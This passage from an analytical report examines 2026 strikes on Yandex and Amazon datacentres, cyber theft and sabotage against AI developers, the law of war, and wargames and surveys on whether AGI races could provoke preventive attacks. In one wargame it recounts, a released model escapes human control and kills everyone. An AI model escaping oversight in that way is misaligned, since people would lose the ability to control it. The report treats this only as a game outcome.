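Yandex recovered faster than Amazon had. Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) reported that Yandex's main services began to return on 11 October, the day of the third strike. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reported that by 29 October the company had restored the key functions of every service. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones*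 (2026) cites an industry source who thought deliveries of new equipment could take six months.

### What recovery showed about redundancy

Cloud companies protect against breakdowns by spreading work over several sites. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of datacentres far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one zone. If each of three zones is down 1 per cent of the time, and the causes are unrelated, two or more will be down together only about 0.03 per cent of the time, or less than three hours a year.

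Failures caused by an attack are related, because an enemy that can reach one zone can probably reach the next. Iran took two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE offline on the same day. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this defeated the standard methods of redundancy. Yandex had also prepared for single failures. It regularly practised shutting down one of its six datacentres and moving the load to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Ukraine shut down two and damaged a third within four days.

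Backups survived much better than the buildings. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported that Yandex recovered 97.16 per cent of the data customers kept in its cloud, and customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Backups would protect an AI model's weights in the same way.

### How cloud sites compare with training sites

The datacentres hit so far are smaller than the ones that train the most advanced models. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts Yandex's Kaluga site at 63 megawatts, and the three Yandex sites together have about 115. The biggest training sites already in use have hundreds of megawatts each, and the complex that the UAE is planning for American AI companies would need 5,000. A few drones would probably disable a smaller share of a site that large, though damage to its power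 supply or cooling could stop far more chips than the drones hit.

The three Yandex sites contained all of the company's AI supercomputers, so the strikes give some evidence of how such attacks affect an AI developer. Yandex said the supercomputers were undamaged, and by 26 October it had moved all three and was setting them up elsewhere, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex has a reason to play down its losses, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its account. If it is true, Yandex lost some weeks of training but no AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations had predicted a longer setback because Russia can't easily replace American chips.

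The Yandex supercomputers were small enough to move. When the company announced them in 2021, they had fewer than 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips in total. By the export controls' measure of performance, that equals about 1,200 H200s, which would take more than six years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The supercomputers were also independent machines that could run in different places. A frontier developer may link tens of thousands of chips or more for one training run, and could hardly move them by lorry and restart within weeks.

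A training run is easier to interrupt than a cloud service but also easier to resume. Thousands of chips work on one model in step, so a fault in part of the system can halt all of it. Developers therefore save copies of the partly trained model at short intervals. If they keep those copies elsewhere, a strike would destroy only hours or days of work, and the developer could continue on other chips, though finding enough of them could be hard. Yandex sent its cloud customers to three competitors, but few companies keep a spare cluster of the newest chips. A large American developer could instead use chips that normally serve its customers, which would reduce its revenue but might avoid most of the delay.

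### Whether any strike was meant to deny an AI lead

Iran struck Amazon datacentres a day after it came under attack, when it was also firing drones and missiles at other targets across the Gulf. It did not present the strikes as an attempt to slow American AI. The datacentres hosted ordinary business services, and the leading American models did not depend on them.

The case for an AI motive is stronger in Russia. Reuters wrote that the Ukrainian strikes appeared to target Russia's ambition to match American and Chinese AI. The best evidence is the strike on the Sberbank site at Balakovo, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as still under construction. Russian state media had reported that the site would host the country's biggest supercomputer from 2027. The strike did little to disrupt daily life, but could have delayed a future Russian capability.

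Even so, Ukraine probably wasn't trying to stop Russia from taking the lead in AI, because nobody expected Russia to take it. Sberbank estimated that Russian models were up to nine months behind the leaders, while a university aligned with the Kremlin put the gap at three to five years. This means that r, the chance that the feared power shift is real in the earlier condition for preventive attack, was close to zero. Ukraine had also been attacking refineries, power stations, ports and e-commerce companies, and *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) treats the datacentre strikes as an extension of that campaign against the Russian economy. Ukraine may well have wanted to weaken Russian military AI too, but a country already at war has reason to do that whatever it expects of AGI.

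These attacks are weak evidence about whether a government would start a conflict over AI, but stronger evidence about what would happen to datacentres once a war had begun, for example over Taiwan. Three governments with very different militaries chose to attack datacentres within eight months, two of them partly in retaliation.

Russia's thousands of nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine, which has none, from striking datacentres deep inside Russia. Iran hit the property of an American company despite the United States' nuclear weapons. Ukraine and Iran were already under heavy attack and had less to lose than China or the United States would have in peacetime. But their attacks give reason to doubt that a nuclear power's datacentres would be safe in a conventional war.

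### Theft and sabotage by hackers

Most publicly known state cyber operations against the AI industry involve theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while working with Chinese technology companies. The files described how to build and run such a system, and that knowledge may be worth more to a competitor than a single finished model. The conviction means that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would, but not that the government directed him.

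Chip companies have been targets for longer. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that hackers linked to China had spent more than two years inside the networks of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, looking for chip designs. In 2025 the security company Proofpoint reported that several China-aligned groups had sent deceptive emails to Taiwanese chip firms and to analysts who follow the industry.

Attempts to hack AI developers have had mixed results. In 2024, OpenAI said that a group it suspected was based in China had emailed malware to its employees, but that the attempt had failed. According to The New York Times, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023, but the company believed he was a private individual.

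Spies also go through cloud companies to reach those companies' customers. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft, including the account of Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department was writing the chip controls. The United States spies on Chinese technology companies as well. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's networks.

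Public reports of sabotage are much rarer. DeepSeek restricted new registrations in January 2025 because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese researchers traced some of the traffic to American internet addresses, but attackers routinely send traffic through other people's computers, so an address doesn't show who was responsible. The group Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for ChatGPT outages in November 2023, and American prosecutors later charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group. In both cases the attackers flooded a public service with traffic, which keeps users out but does not normally interfere with training.

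In the clearest public example of someone sabotaging AI training, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs. It later sued him. ByteDance denied online rumours that he had disrupted 8,000 chips and caused huge financial losses. The case shows that an insider can damage training for a while before colleagues find the cause, which is what a foreign intelligence service would want to do.

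None of the well-known cases shows a state damaging a rival's AI training to slow it. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the victim might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, as happened with Stuxnet. A company that suspected sabotage might also keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. But spies have a reason to avoid sabotage, because they could lose access that took years to gain if the victim discovers it.

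States prepare to sabotage their rivals in wartime. American agencies said in February 2024 that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and communications companies so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Such an attack could stop a datacentre by cutting off its power, without breaking into any AI company's computers.

### Changes in protection, insurance and siting

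Yandex has changed more than any other company. It opened availability zones at undisclosed locations and began applying backup rules to customers by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. It also rewrote its terms of service to exclude liability for drone strikes, which leaves customers to bear the loss or insure against it.

A modest cloud site is much easier to hide than a frontier training site. A developer could divide its chips among smaller sites, but closely linked chips train large models more efficiently.

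Russia's digital ministry is discussing with the defence ministry how to protect datacentres. A decree that President Putin signed in August already lets the state take over the running of poorly protected facilities. A Russian military blogger praised Sberbank for guarding its site better than Yandex had. The lack of outages is poor evidence that Sberbank did so, since an unfinished datacentre runs few services that could go down.

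The strikes in the Gulf have affected plans for AI much more than AI itself. Iran has threatened the UAE's planned complex by name. OpenAI, which was supposed to be its first tenant and eventually take a fifth of its capacity, had not signed a lease by September, and the Emirati government was reportedly reviewing the project. The Council on Foreign Relations also reports that insurance for such sites has become more expensive, and that Iran's security chief warned in October that datacentres would be targets again if the fighting resumed.

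A threat can therefore delay planned datacentres, and it costs far less than destroying a finished one. Threats work best where developers can choose another country. American companies can build at home instead, so Iran may have changed where they put their chips without reducing how many they have. China would find it harder to frighten investors away from Texas, which cheap drones launched from Chinese territory cannot reach.

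### Datacentres under the law of war

A single datacentre often serves both military and civilian customers. The main rules on attacking such targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran have not ratified it, but most lawyers think its central rules bind every state as customary law.

An attacker may target an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A datacentre that runs an army's targeting software can meet this test even if most of its customers are civilians. Even then, the attacker must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

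Lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. If patients die because a hospital loses its records, their deaths count, provided the attacker could have foreseen them. An inconvenience such as being unable to order a taxi probably doesn't count as harm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records the view of most of its experts that data is not an "object" that the rules protect. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that this view would leave civilians' most important records without legal protection.

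Iran and Russia both said that the datacentres they hit helped enemy forces, which would be a valid reason under these rules if it was true of each site. Zelensky's explanation is legally weaker, because the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need to show that the Yandex sites contributed to Russia's war effort, and it might be able to. Even if its targets were lawful, Iran also has to justify using force in the UAE and Bahrain at all.

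A preventive attack on a training site in peacetime would be harder to defend legally. The UN Charter allows a state to use force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Even in wartime, an attacker could hardly claim a definite military advantage from destroying the site based on a guess that the model would one day become AGI. A wartime attack becomes easier to justify as armed forces come to depend on commercial AI, because a site that trains the next model may also be running the current one for the military.

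## Strategy games and survey experiments

The datacentre strikes of 2026 provide little evidence about whether a government would start a conflict over AI. Researchers have studied that decision by putting people in invented crises and recording their choices. In a strategy game, a small group spends hours working through a crisis. In a survey experiment, researchers ask hundreds of people a short question and randomly vary one or more of its details.

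### Advising a president in Two Moonshots

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted direct government support.

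Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This belief also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

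These beliefs correspond to terms in the earlier condition for preventive attack. The first-mover advantage is p − q, the share a state would lose by letting the power shift happen. Participants also argued about whether to believe China's timetable and the American company's claim, which was partly an argument about r, the chance that the shift is real.

A more aggressive response could be non-military. Participants often recommended investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data, which are all ways of racing harder. The scenario also has an American company apparently leading by the second turn, so it is a poor test of what a government would do if it expected to lose.

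Probably few people took part. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister exercise about an AI-designed virus that had 119 participants in ten runs. At the same average, six runs would involve about 70 people. Participants also had existing beliefs. Someone already hostile to China might both expect AGI to be decisive and want a tougher response, without the first opinion causing the second.

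### Attacks by the trailing side in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing AI companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. It can also keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

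*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents lessons that three people who helped design the game and ran it drew from 43 sessions held between 2020 and 2024. The paper reports that in "quite a few games" the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from reaching the game's most advanced level of AI, which includes AGI. The attacker was usually a government working with a domestic company. Many of the attacks were cyber operations, but some games ended in open military conflict, and in a few the players used nuclear weapons.

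The attacks tended to come near the end, when a rival was about to deploy its system, as in Bas and Coe's model of attacks on nuclear programmes. Players also seemed to feel that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force did, which fits Mueller's expectation that smaller attacks would be harder to deter.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw careful safety work on the leading AI wasted because the trailing state started a conflict to avoid living under its rival's dominance. They concluded that a good outcome often required an agreement guaranteeing that each government could keep its independence and values. They also raised the commitment problem by asking what would stop the winner from breaking such an agreement once it had AGI. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one usually cheated.

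In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized TSMC's chip factories, mainly to gain computing power. This set American companies back significantly but did not stop them. Theft was more common than any of these attacks. Players regularly stole model weights or research secrets, and a team that had led for the whole game could lose its advantage in the last turn because it had neglected security.

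### What the players chose and what the designers decided

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

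The players chose the export ban, but the moderator linked it to an invasion. The episode is therefore evidence of what one expert on AI strategy thinks export controls might lead to, not of how a team playing China would respond to them. In the moderator's story, the game ended with a powerful model killing everyone rather than with a war over Taiwan. One team had released the model without knowing whether it was safe, and it escaped human control.

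Most results of Intelligence Rising mix players' choices with the designers' assumptions in this way.

| Event | What players decided | What the rules, dice or facilitator decided |
|---|---|---|
| The trailing side attacks | Whether to attack, and how | How close the leader was, and whether the attack worked |
| China seizes or blockades Taiwan | Whether to do it | How much the loss of chips slowed American companies |
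| An agreement breaks down | Whether to cheat | How easy it was to cheat |
| A team deploys an unsafe AI | Whether to deploy or delay | Whether the AI was safe |

The most important assumption in Intelligence Rising is that AGI or something like it is close and would transform the world. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously, but they later found the faster pace more accurate than their own forecasts. They also wrote the rules so that companies would get ahead of governments that did not act early. Military and cyber power count towards winning, which rewards players for building them up. A team that attacks is therefore responding to a power shift that is real in the game, while a government would have to decide without knowing whether the shift was real.

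Players also know roughly when the session will end, and they do not have to govern a country afterward. A known last round makes cooperation harder, as it does in formal models of repeated play, so some of the attacks in the closing minutes may have happened because the game was nearly over.

The players' choice to deploy is more informative. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons, and no team took it. Many of these players knew a lot about AI risk and had spent the game talking about safety. The rules created the race but allowed teams to wait. This fits the racing models' prediction that competitors will trade safety for speed, though waiting would also have meant giving up a chance to win the game.

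### Survey experiments on preventive strikes

Survey experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than these games can. If researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story, any large difference in their answers is probably due to the detail that changed.

The political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published the best-known experiment on preventive strikes in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). They surveyed about 760 people in Britain and 1,270 in the United States. Respondents read about an unnamed country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had refused all requests to stop. They also read that attacking its nuclear sites now could prevent it from making any bombs. Only some versions described the country as a democracy.

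| Country surveyed | Support for a strike on a non-democracy | Support for a strike on a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34 per cent | 21 per cent | 13 points |
| United States | 53 per cent | 42 per cent | 11 points |

The British sample was small, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 points. Respondents were more reluctant to attack a democracy mainly because they found it less threatening and thought attacking it was morally worse. Expectations of a costlier war or a greater chance of failure mattered much less. The result agrees with Fuhrmann's list of real attacks on nuclear facilities, none of which hit a democracy.

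For AI, the differences between the levels of support in this table are more useful than the levels themselves. The differences suggest that Americans would be more willing to support an attack on a Chinese AI programme than on an identical one in a democracy. The levels don't show that half of Americans would support bombing Chinese datacentres, because the imaginary country had no nuclear weapons yet, and respondents knew that the danger was close and that a strike could remove it. China can retaliate against American cities, and nobody could promise that a strike would stop its AI programme.

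In another 2013 experiment, *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would rather use nuclear or conventional weapons to destroy an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a bomb. When both had a 90 per cent chance of working, 19 per cent of respondents preferred nuclear weapons. When the conventional attack had only a 45 per cent chance, just over half did. This shows that an official estimate of success can greatly change how much force the public will accept. But the experiment took the attack for granted, so it doesn't show that better odds make people more willing to strike.

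The same method could test the beliefs that divided RAND's participants. Researchers could tell some respondents that a rival's AGI would give it a permanent lead and others that the lead would last a year, and compare support for export controls, sabotage and strikes. They could also vary the chance that the rival's project would succeed.

Members of the public do not order attacks, but their opinions may influence the people who do. In a later study, Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that Israeli parliamentarians were more willing to use military force in a hypothetical crisis when they read that the public supported it. Public opinion would have less influence on covert sabotage, because voters would not know about it.

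### Decisions without consequences

Games probably make attacks look more likely than they are. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, warns that games give players a "strong bias toward action" that real decision-makers do not share. Players want something to happen, and they may try a blockade or a missile strike out of curiosity. Doing nothing makes for a dull game, but American presidents chose it when they considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes.

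The lack of real stakes could also make players too calm. They aren't afraid of losing their country, and that fear might push a real leader towards a gamble that looks foolish in a game. The participants in Two Moonshots were playing advisers, though, who can recommend a drastic step more easily than a president can order it.

The results also depend on who plays. People who already cared about AI risk were heavily represented in Intelligence Rising, and all five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism community, which has a strong interest in AI risk. Most players were American or European and found Western roles easier to play, so the Chinese team's actions may reflect Western ideas about China more than Beijing's likely behaviour. Even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

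The number of games is too small for reliable percentages. If the "most recent games" of Intelligence Rising were the last 15, and China invaded Taiwan in five of them, the underlying rate could be from about 12 to 62 per cent. That range assumes the games were independent, but the same three facilitators ran them and compared notes. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so phrases such as "quite a few" depend partly on memory.

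Some researchers now design games to produce more data. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a game with 580 players about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Players who feared their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players overconfident about their ability to hack the enemy's systems, because they attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. If this carries over to AI, a government that thinks its AI can disarm a rival may be more dangerous than one that fears being disarmed.

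Tantalus, a game also described in War on the Rocks, tests deterrence more directly. Each player chooses an action and then receives any threats that other players have made in response. Comparing what players intended with what they did after a threat could help show which threats work.

By late 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions of its exercises, using nine scenarios. Rich Girven, who described the programme, said its aim was "not prediction but preparedness". That aim is reasonable because a group that has argued about whether AGI gives a lasting lead will know before a crisis which facts it needs. But rehearsing a crisis might also make drastic options seem more normal to the people who may have to consider them.

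Senior American officials have held similar exercises. Jake Sullivan told TIME that in 2022, as Biden's national security adviser, he began a series of meetings to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out moves the United States and China might make against each other. These players had real responsibility for the decisions they were rehearsing, but the details are classified and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

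## Analysts' estimates of whether AGI would lead to preventive attack

The players in these games had to accept that AGI was close and would transform the world. Analysts estimating the real risk of attack have to judge whether leaders would accept that too, and their estimates differ widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make its rivals less afraid of an American lead, places Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed MAIM, at the high extreme. It contrasts them with Zachary Burdette and his RAND colleagues, who think war is unlikely.

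### Four variables

Burdette and Hiwot Demelash have published the most systematic estimate. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, quotes the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The pressure to attack depends on four variables:

- what kind of power shift the state expects
- how well the available preventive measures would work
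- what those measures would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable

The first three correspond roughly to terms in the earlier condition for preventive attack, but the fourth is new. Suppose a war would do a country 100 units of harm whenever it came, and fighting now would rule out a later war. Fighting now adds 90 units to the harm its leaders expect if they put the chance of a later war at 10 per cent, but only 10 units if they put it at 90 per cent. Moltke made this argument to the Kaiser in 1912. Burdette and Demelash also count excessive demands by a stronger rival as a form of conflict, so a government could think conflict inevitable without expecting an invasion.

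Some analysts think the danger of preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly and permanently. They consider the danger smaller if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind can hope to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash think leaders might launch a preventive attack if they held four beliefs at once: that AGI would shift the balance of power decisively and irrevocably, that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, that force could prevent this, and that they could use force without starting a general war that destroyed them anyway. If each belief had an even chance, independently of the others, leaders would hold all four about 6 per cent of the time. The figure is only an illustration, and the beliefs are not really independent,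 since a leader terrified of a rival's AGI may talk himself into thinking that a strike would work.

Their low estimate applies to war, not to covert sabotage.

### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, and their variables help to explain why. A country that already had AGI might expect it to make an attack more effective and limit the damage from retaliation. A country that was behind would be attacking a stronger opponent.

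An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes how a monopoly on AGI might tempt a country to attack before its rivals had AGI too. In its hypothetical example, AGI pilots millions of combat drones with the skill of a fighter ace and sets the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to work on an enemy's cyber defences. But the article also notes that some of those rivals could destroy the attacker with nuclear weapons.

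The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. One reason was that American bombs could not have kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. A country with AGI could face a similar problem if its AI was highly capable but its factories had not yet built the drones it needed.

An attack by a country with a monopoly on AGI could also be less likely overall, because a country has to get a monopoly first. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that one country holds AGI alone for long enough to act, and a 20 per cent chance that it then attacks. The risk from this route is 2 per cent. If there is a 60 per cent chance that one country comes to fear the other is about to reach AGI, and a 5 per cent chance that it then attacks, the risk is 3 per cent. The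 overall risk from fear is higher in this example, even though a country with a monopoly is four times as likely to attack. With Chinese models only months behind, a long monopoly does not look like the obvious outcome.

AGI might also help states make binding commitments and monitor arms control agreements, a possibility Rendall and colleagues mention. If so, its owner would be easier to trust, which would weaken the commitment problem that makes power shifts dangerous. But this help would come only once AGI exists, and a country worried about losing the race has to decide before then whether to attack.

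### Whether falling behind would be fatal

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon disputes a common assumption among people who fear losing the race, that the winner could conquer or dictate to the loser. He means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as AGI.

Fearon's best example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country that small would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now that North Korea has them, no country can safely invade it, so its neighbours' wealth hardly matters. The United States has also been unable to make it give up its weapons. Fearon thinks the United States could not conquer a nuclear-armed China even if AGI made the American economy several times larger.

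Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. A serious crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that has fallen behind in AI can still accept a high risk when its survival is at stake.

This reduces the motive for attack. In the earlier worked example, a declining state expected its share to fall from 0.6 to 0.2 and, with no other doubts, would accept a war that cost up to 3.2. If its nuclear weapons kept its share from falling below 0.5, it would accept only a war that cost less than 0.5.

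Fearon considers several ways AGI might cancel out nuclear weapons. Hacking a rival's command systems would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, a country could keep them in a large lake. A perfect missile defence would encourage rivals to deliver bombs by other means, and Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon allows one exception, mass mind control, but doubts that nuclear strategy would then be among anyone's top five problems.

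Fearon also objects to how people argue about superintelligence. He argues that if analysts may assume it has any power that physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, including one's own. He prefers to ask what it could not do, such as predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and give the example of viruses, which were hard to imagine before modern medicine. They compare humans wondering whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their logic is right, but a government has little idea what to attack, or when, if nobody can describe the threat, so such a threat is a poor reason to start a war.

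Fearon's argument applies better to a country's survival than to its other interests. He accepts that AGI could help a state take territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and that China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He expects AGI to help defenders more in general, since attackers have to cross open ground, but he concedes that defenders need time to adapt. A sudden lead in AI could therefore decide a war over Taiwan even if it could never threaten Washington or Beijing, and either government might care enough about Taiwan to act preventively.

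### What leaders believe

Mueller's chapter in the same collection makes Fearon's conclusion less reassuring, because a leader who has never heard Fearon's argument, or does not accept it, may still expect AGI to disarm him. Brundage, also in the collection, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

Mueller nevertheless expects deterrence to hold in most cases. AI would cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive for using force and led them to believe that force was worth the risk. Governments are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war, largely because leaders avoid risks they know to be large. Mueller sees no reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. That belief would make them more afraid of waiting,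 and they might then accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

Doubt about superintelligence currently makes preventive war less likely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and training a model looks harmless to anyone who regards superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion, with each generation rapidly building a better one, because leaders would no longer have those doubts and would also have little time to think.

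Such an explosion might not be obvious to outsiders. The developer would see it first, and the rival might learn of it only from spies or from the behaviour of frightened officials. A government that hid its breakthrough might avoid provoking an attack, but its rival would then have more reason to suspect a breakthrough whenever it saw no sign of one.

American leaders already talk as if winning the AI race would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his decisions, which are better evidence of his beliefs than slogans are, suggest that he believes this less strongly. A president who thought the first country to reach AGI would rule the others would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

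Clark says that government advisers who convince leaders that AGI will change everything may help society prepare but also make an attack more likely. He does not think this risk is enough to justify silence. Mueller points out that AI companies and their backers have strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do, because doing so attracts investment, and that the US government has a small voice by comparison. A rival's intelligence service may struggle to distinguish promotional claims from real warnings.

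### Evidence on the speed of progress

Experts disagreed in 2025 about the speed of AI progress, which bears directly on the first of Burdette and Demelash's variables. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought countries would then need more than a few years to build it into their economies and armed forces. Brundage expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027.

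Some evidence from late 2026 favours the faster view. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

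Google DeepMind had reported the opposite that October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company found no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two companies may also differ in how much they use AI for research, or in what they measure.

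If progress doubles in speed, a seven-month lag will mean as large a gap in capability as a fourteen-month lag did before. A government could therefore see its rival move further ahead even though the gap in time had not changed. That still falls well short of a shift in military power. METR measured how well models do set tasks, and Fearon's point about factories applies to weapon designs too. Even a good design has to be built, and an army has to make thousands of further decisions before it can use the weapon.

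Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect little temptation to attack. They think the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and that a country with a temporary lead will be too unsure how large the lead is or how long it will last to risk anything dramatic. They also expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible, because the private companies making them want publicity. The METR assessment weakens that last point. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Such evidence would also help a foreign government judge how close a company is to AGI, so outsiders may have to guess more as AI improves.

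Codebreaking is a more direct sign that governments see security value in frontier AI. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

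The agency's request to supervise the research is consistent with ordinary caution about encryption that everyone uses, including the US government. It does not show that American officials expect a decisive strategic advantage. A Chinese official might be more suspicious, because the agency's work includes breaking codes. China could not easily check whether that suspicion was correct, and the suspicion increases the power shift China expects even if it is wrong.

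### Whether China would attack

China might not attack even if it expected American superintelligence to be disastrous for it. In his deterrence analysis, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, Oscar Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China will expect a superintelligent America to disempower it almost completely, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. The estimate assumes that no other country has similar AI. Delaney stresses that the size of the gap matters more than who finishes first, since a lead of a week would not give the United States supremacy.

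Delaney's 70 per cent is one analyst's judgement about a belief, and Chinese scepticism about superintelligence counts against it. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in the Chinese government's AI policy but does not guide China's AI developers as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. A government that cares more about using AI in factories and services than about being first to build AGI will be less alarmed if another country builds it first.

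Even if China takes AGI seriously, it could be what Mueller calls a "fast follower" and copy American work instead of attacking it. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control a private company's AGI. If so, they would fear it less as an instrument of American power, though perhaps more as a source of accidents.

It is uncertain whether following the leader will keep working. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a split between analysts who expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly and those who expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. Chinese developers have kept up so far, trailing by an average of seven months. Published research has helped them, as has distillation, which requires access to a stronger model. If American companies began to keep their best models for their own use, distillation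 would become much harder and stealing the models would become more valuable. If AI research also came to depend mainly on AI that only the leader had, China could fall further behind each month.

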